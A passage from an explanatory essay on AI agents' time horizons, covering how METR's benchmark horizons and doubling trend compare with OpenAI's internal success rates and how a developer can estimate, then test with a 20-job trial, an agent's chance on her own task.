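Together these could account for the whole gap, but no one can tell from the published data how much each contributes. The 80% level also makes the gap look larger than it is in the middle of the curve. Both of Naam's figures are between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty on METR's tasks. If the same is true at these companies, a small change in the success rate would move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

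The comparison is less extreme at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reports success rates for tasks that take two to four hours and for tasks that take four to eight. These rough horizons come from applying METR's formula to those rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
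| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates in a chart Naam cites that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate is for 50% success, it is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's October figure. Faster experts could explain that gap without the other three causes, but only if their speed advantage is at the upper end of the range METR observed.

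None of this makes Naam's figures less useful to someone at OpenAI. A researcher there who wants to know whether an agent will finish a two-hour task should use the company's own success rate and ignore the benchmark.

### Whether the trend carries over

Many people who accept that METR's horizon lengths don't apply to their own work still use its trend. If a company's tasks are harder for agents than METR's, so that every horizon is ten times shorter, horizons still double just as fast. METR considers the long-run doubling time of six to seven months the most important result of its original paper, much more important than any particular model's horizon. The models' horizons cover such a wide range that even errors related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points.

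In January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier.

The 50% horizons in the table, which OpenAI measured on real work, grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 6.4 months for models since 2019. On this rough comparison, horizons on real work at OpenAI seem to have grown at a similar rate.

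At 80%, however, the horizon grew by only about 30% over the same period. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. These figures suggest that agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, while the length of task they can complete dependably grew much less. The 80% row is a long extrapolation, because all the success rates behind the table are below 50%, and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Still, someone who needs dependable results has little reason to expect progress at METR's doubling time.

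The trend may also not transfer because the acceleration that Epoch AI found in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Epoch AI cautions that work without such checks may not have sped up in the same way. Tom Cunningham of METR has also pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimates used instead could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

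Marcus compares extending the trend into the future to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college. In the Bayesian reanalysis, four different growth curves, one of which levels off, fit METR's recent data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the first six years much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence about the past, but it doesn't rule out a limit that the models haven't reached yet.

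The level of a published time horizon doesn't transfer to other work, but there is reasonable support for treating the trend as informative for software work at a 50% success rate. For dependable results, or for work that nobody can score automatically, it is safer to assume that the trend may not transfer either.

### Converting a horizon into a chance on one task

Suppose the developer wants to know how likely Opus 4.6 is to write the date filter for the invoice export correctly on its first attempt, a job that would take her an hour. If she takes the 12-hour horizon literally, METR's fitted curve gives 81%. Each row of the table adds one more adjustment, with a pessimistic, a middle and an optimistic value.

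| Adjustment | Values | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her hour in a newcomer's time | 18, 10 or 5 hours | 44% | 53% | 63% |
| Corrected 50% horizon | 4, 8 or 16 hours | 23% | 46% | 72% |
| Share of passing work she would accept | 40%, 50% or 80% | 9% | 23% | 57% |
| Success that survives gaps in her request | 50%, 80% or 100% | 5% | 18% | 57% |

The first row uses the ratio between METR's contractors and maintainers. The second row uses eight hours, the top of METR's adjusted estimates, because counting failed human attempts would raise those estimates somewhat. The range around it is a factor of two each way, which METR gives as the usual width of its intervals, although the upper side is much wider for Opus 4.6. This row also uses a steeper curve, with a β of 0.8, because errors in the human times made the published curve too shallow.

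The 50% in the third row comes from maintainers' reviews of code that had passed its tests, and the 80% is a guess about a less demanding team. For the fourth row, *LHAW* removed details from requests, and agents kept about 80% of their success on software repairs and about half on tasks that combined outside tools. If she states every requirement, she can use 100% for this row. The last two rows overlap because maintainers reject some work for breaking conventions nobody mentioned, so the middle estimate of 18% is probably a little low.

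The pessimistic and optimistic columns combine adjustments that all go the same way, which is unlikely, but she has no good basis for a narrower range. Her best guess has dropped from four in five to about one in five, and nearly all of the drop comes from the first three rows. Measured in her own time, the published 12 hours becomes a 50% horizon of about 48 minutes before she reviews the work, with a range from 13 minutes to a little over three hours. OpenAI's March figures gave 51 minutes for its own researchers. The close match is luck, since the models and the work differ, but the first two adjustments seem to be about the right size.

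A small trial would be more useful than this calculation. She can choose 20 finished jobs from the past few months that each took someone on her team between half an hour and two hours. For each one, she restores the code to its state before the job, removes the later history because the agent may find the team's solution there and copy it, and gives the agent the original request. She would learn more from 20 different jobs than from five runs each of four jobs, because runs of the same job tend to have the same result.

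If she would accept 8 of the 20 results, her estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 61%. With 4 out of 10, the interval would be 17 to 69%, as wide as the range in the table, but it would still reflect her own code, requests and standards. Once she has the 20 results, she can drop the published horizon and the first three adjustments. She then only needs to check whether the next request is vaguer than the ones in the trial, and to rerun the jobs when she changes the model or the scaffold.
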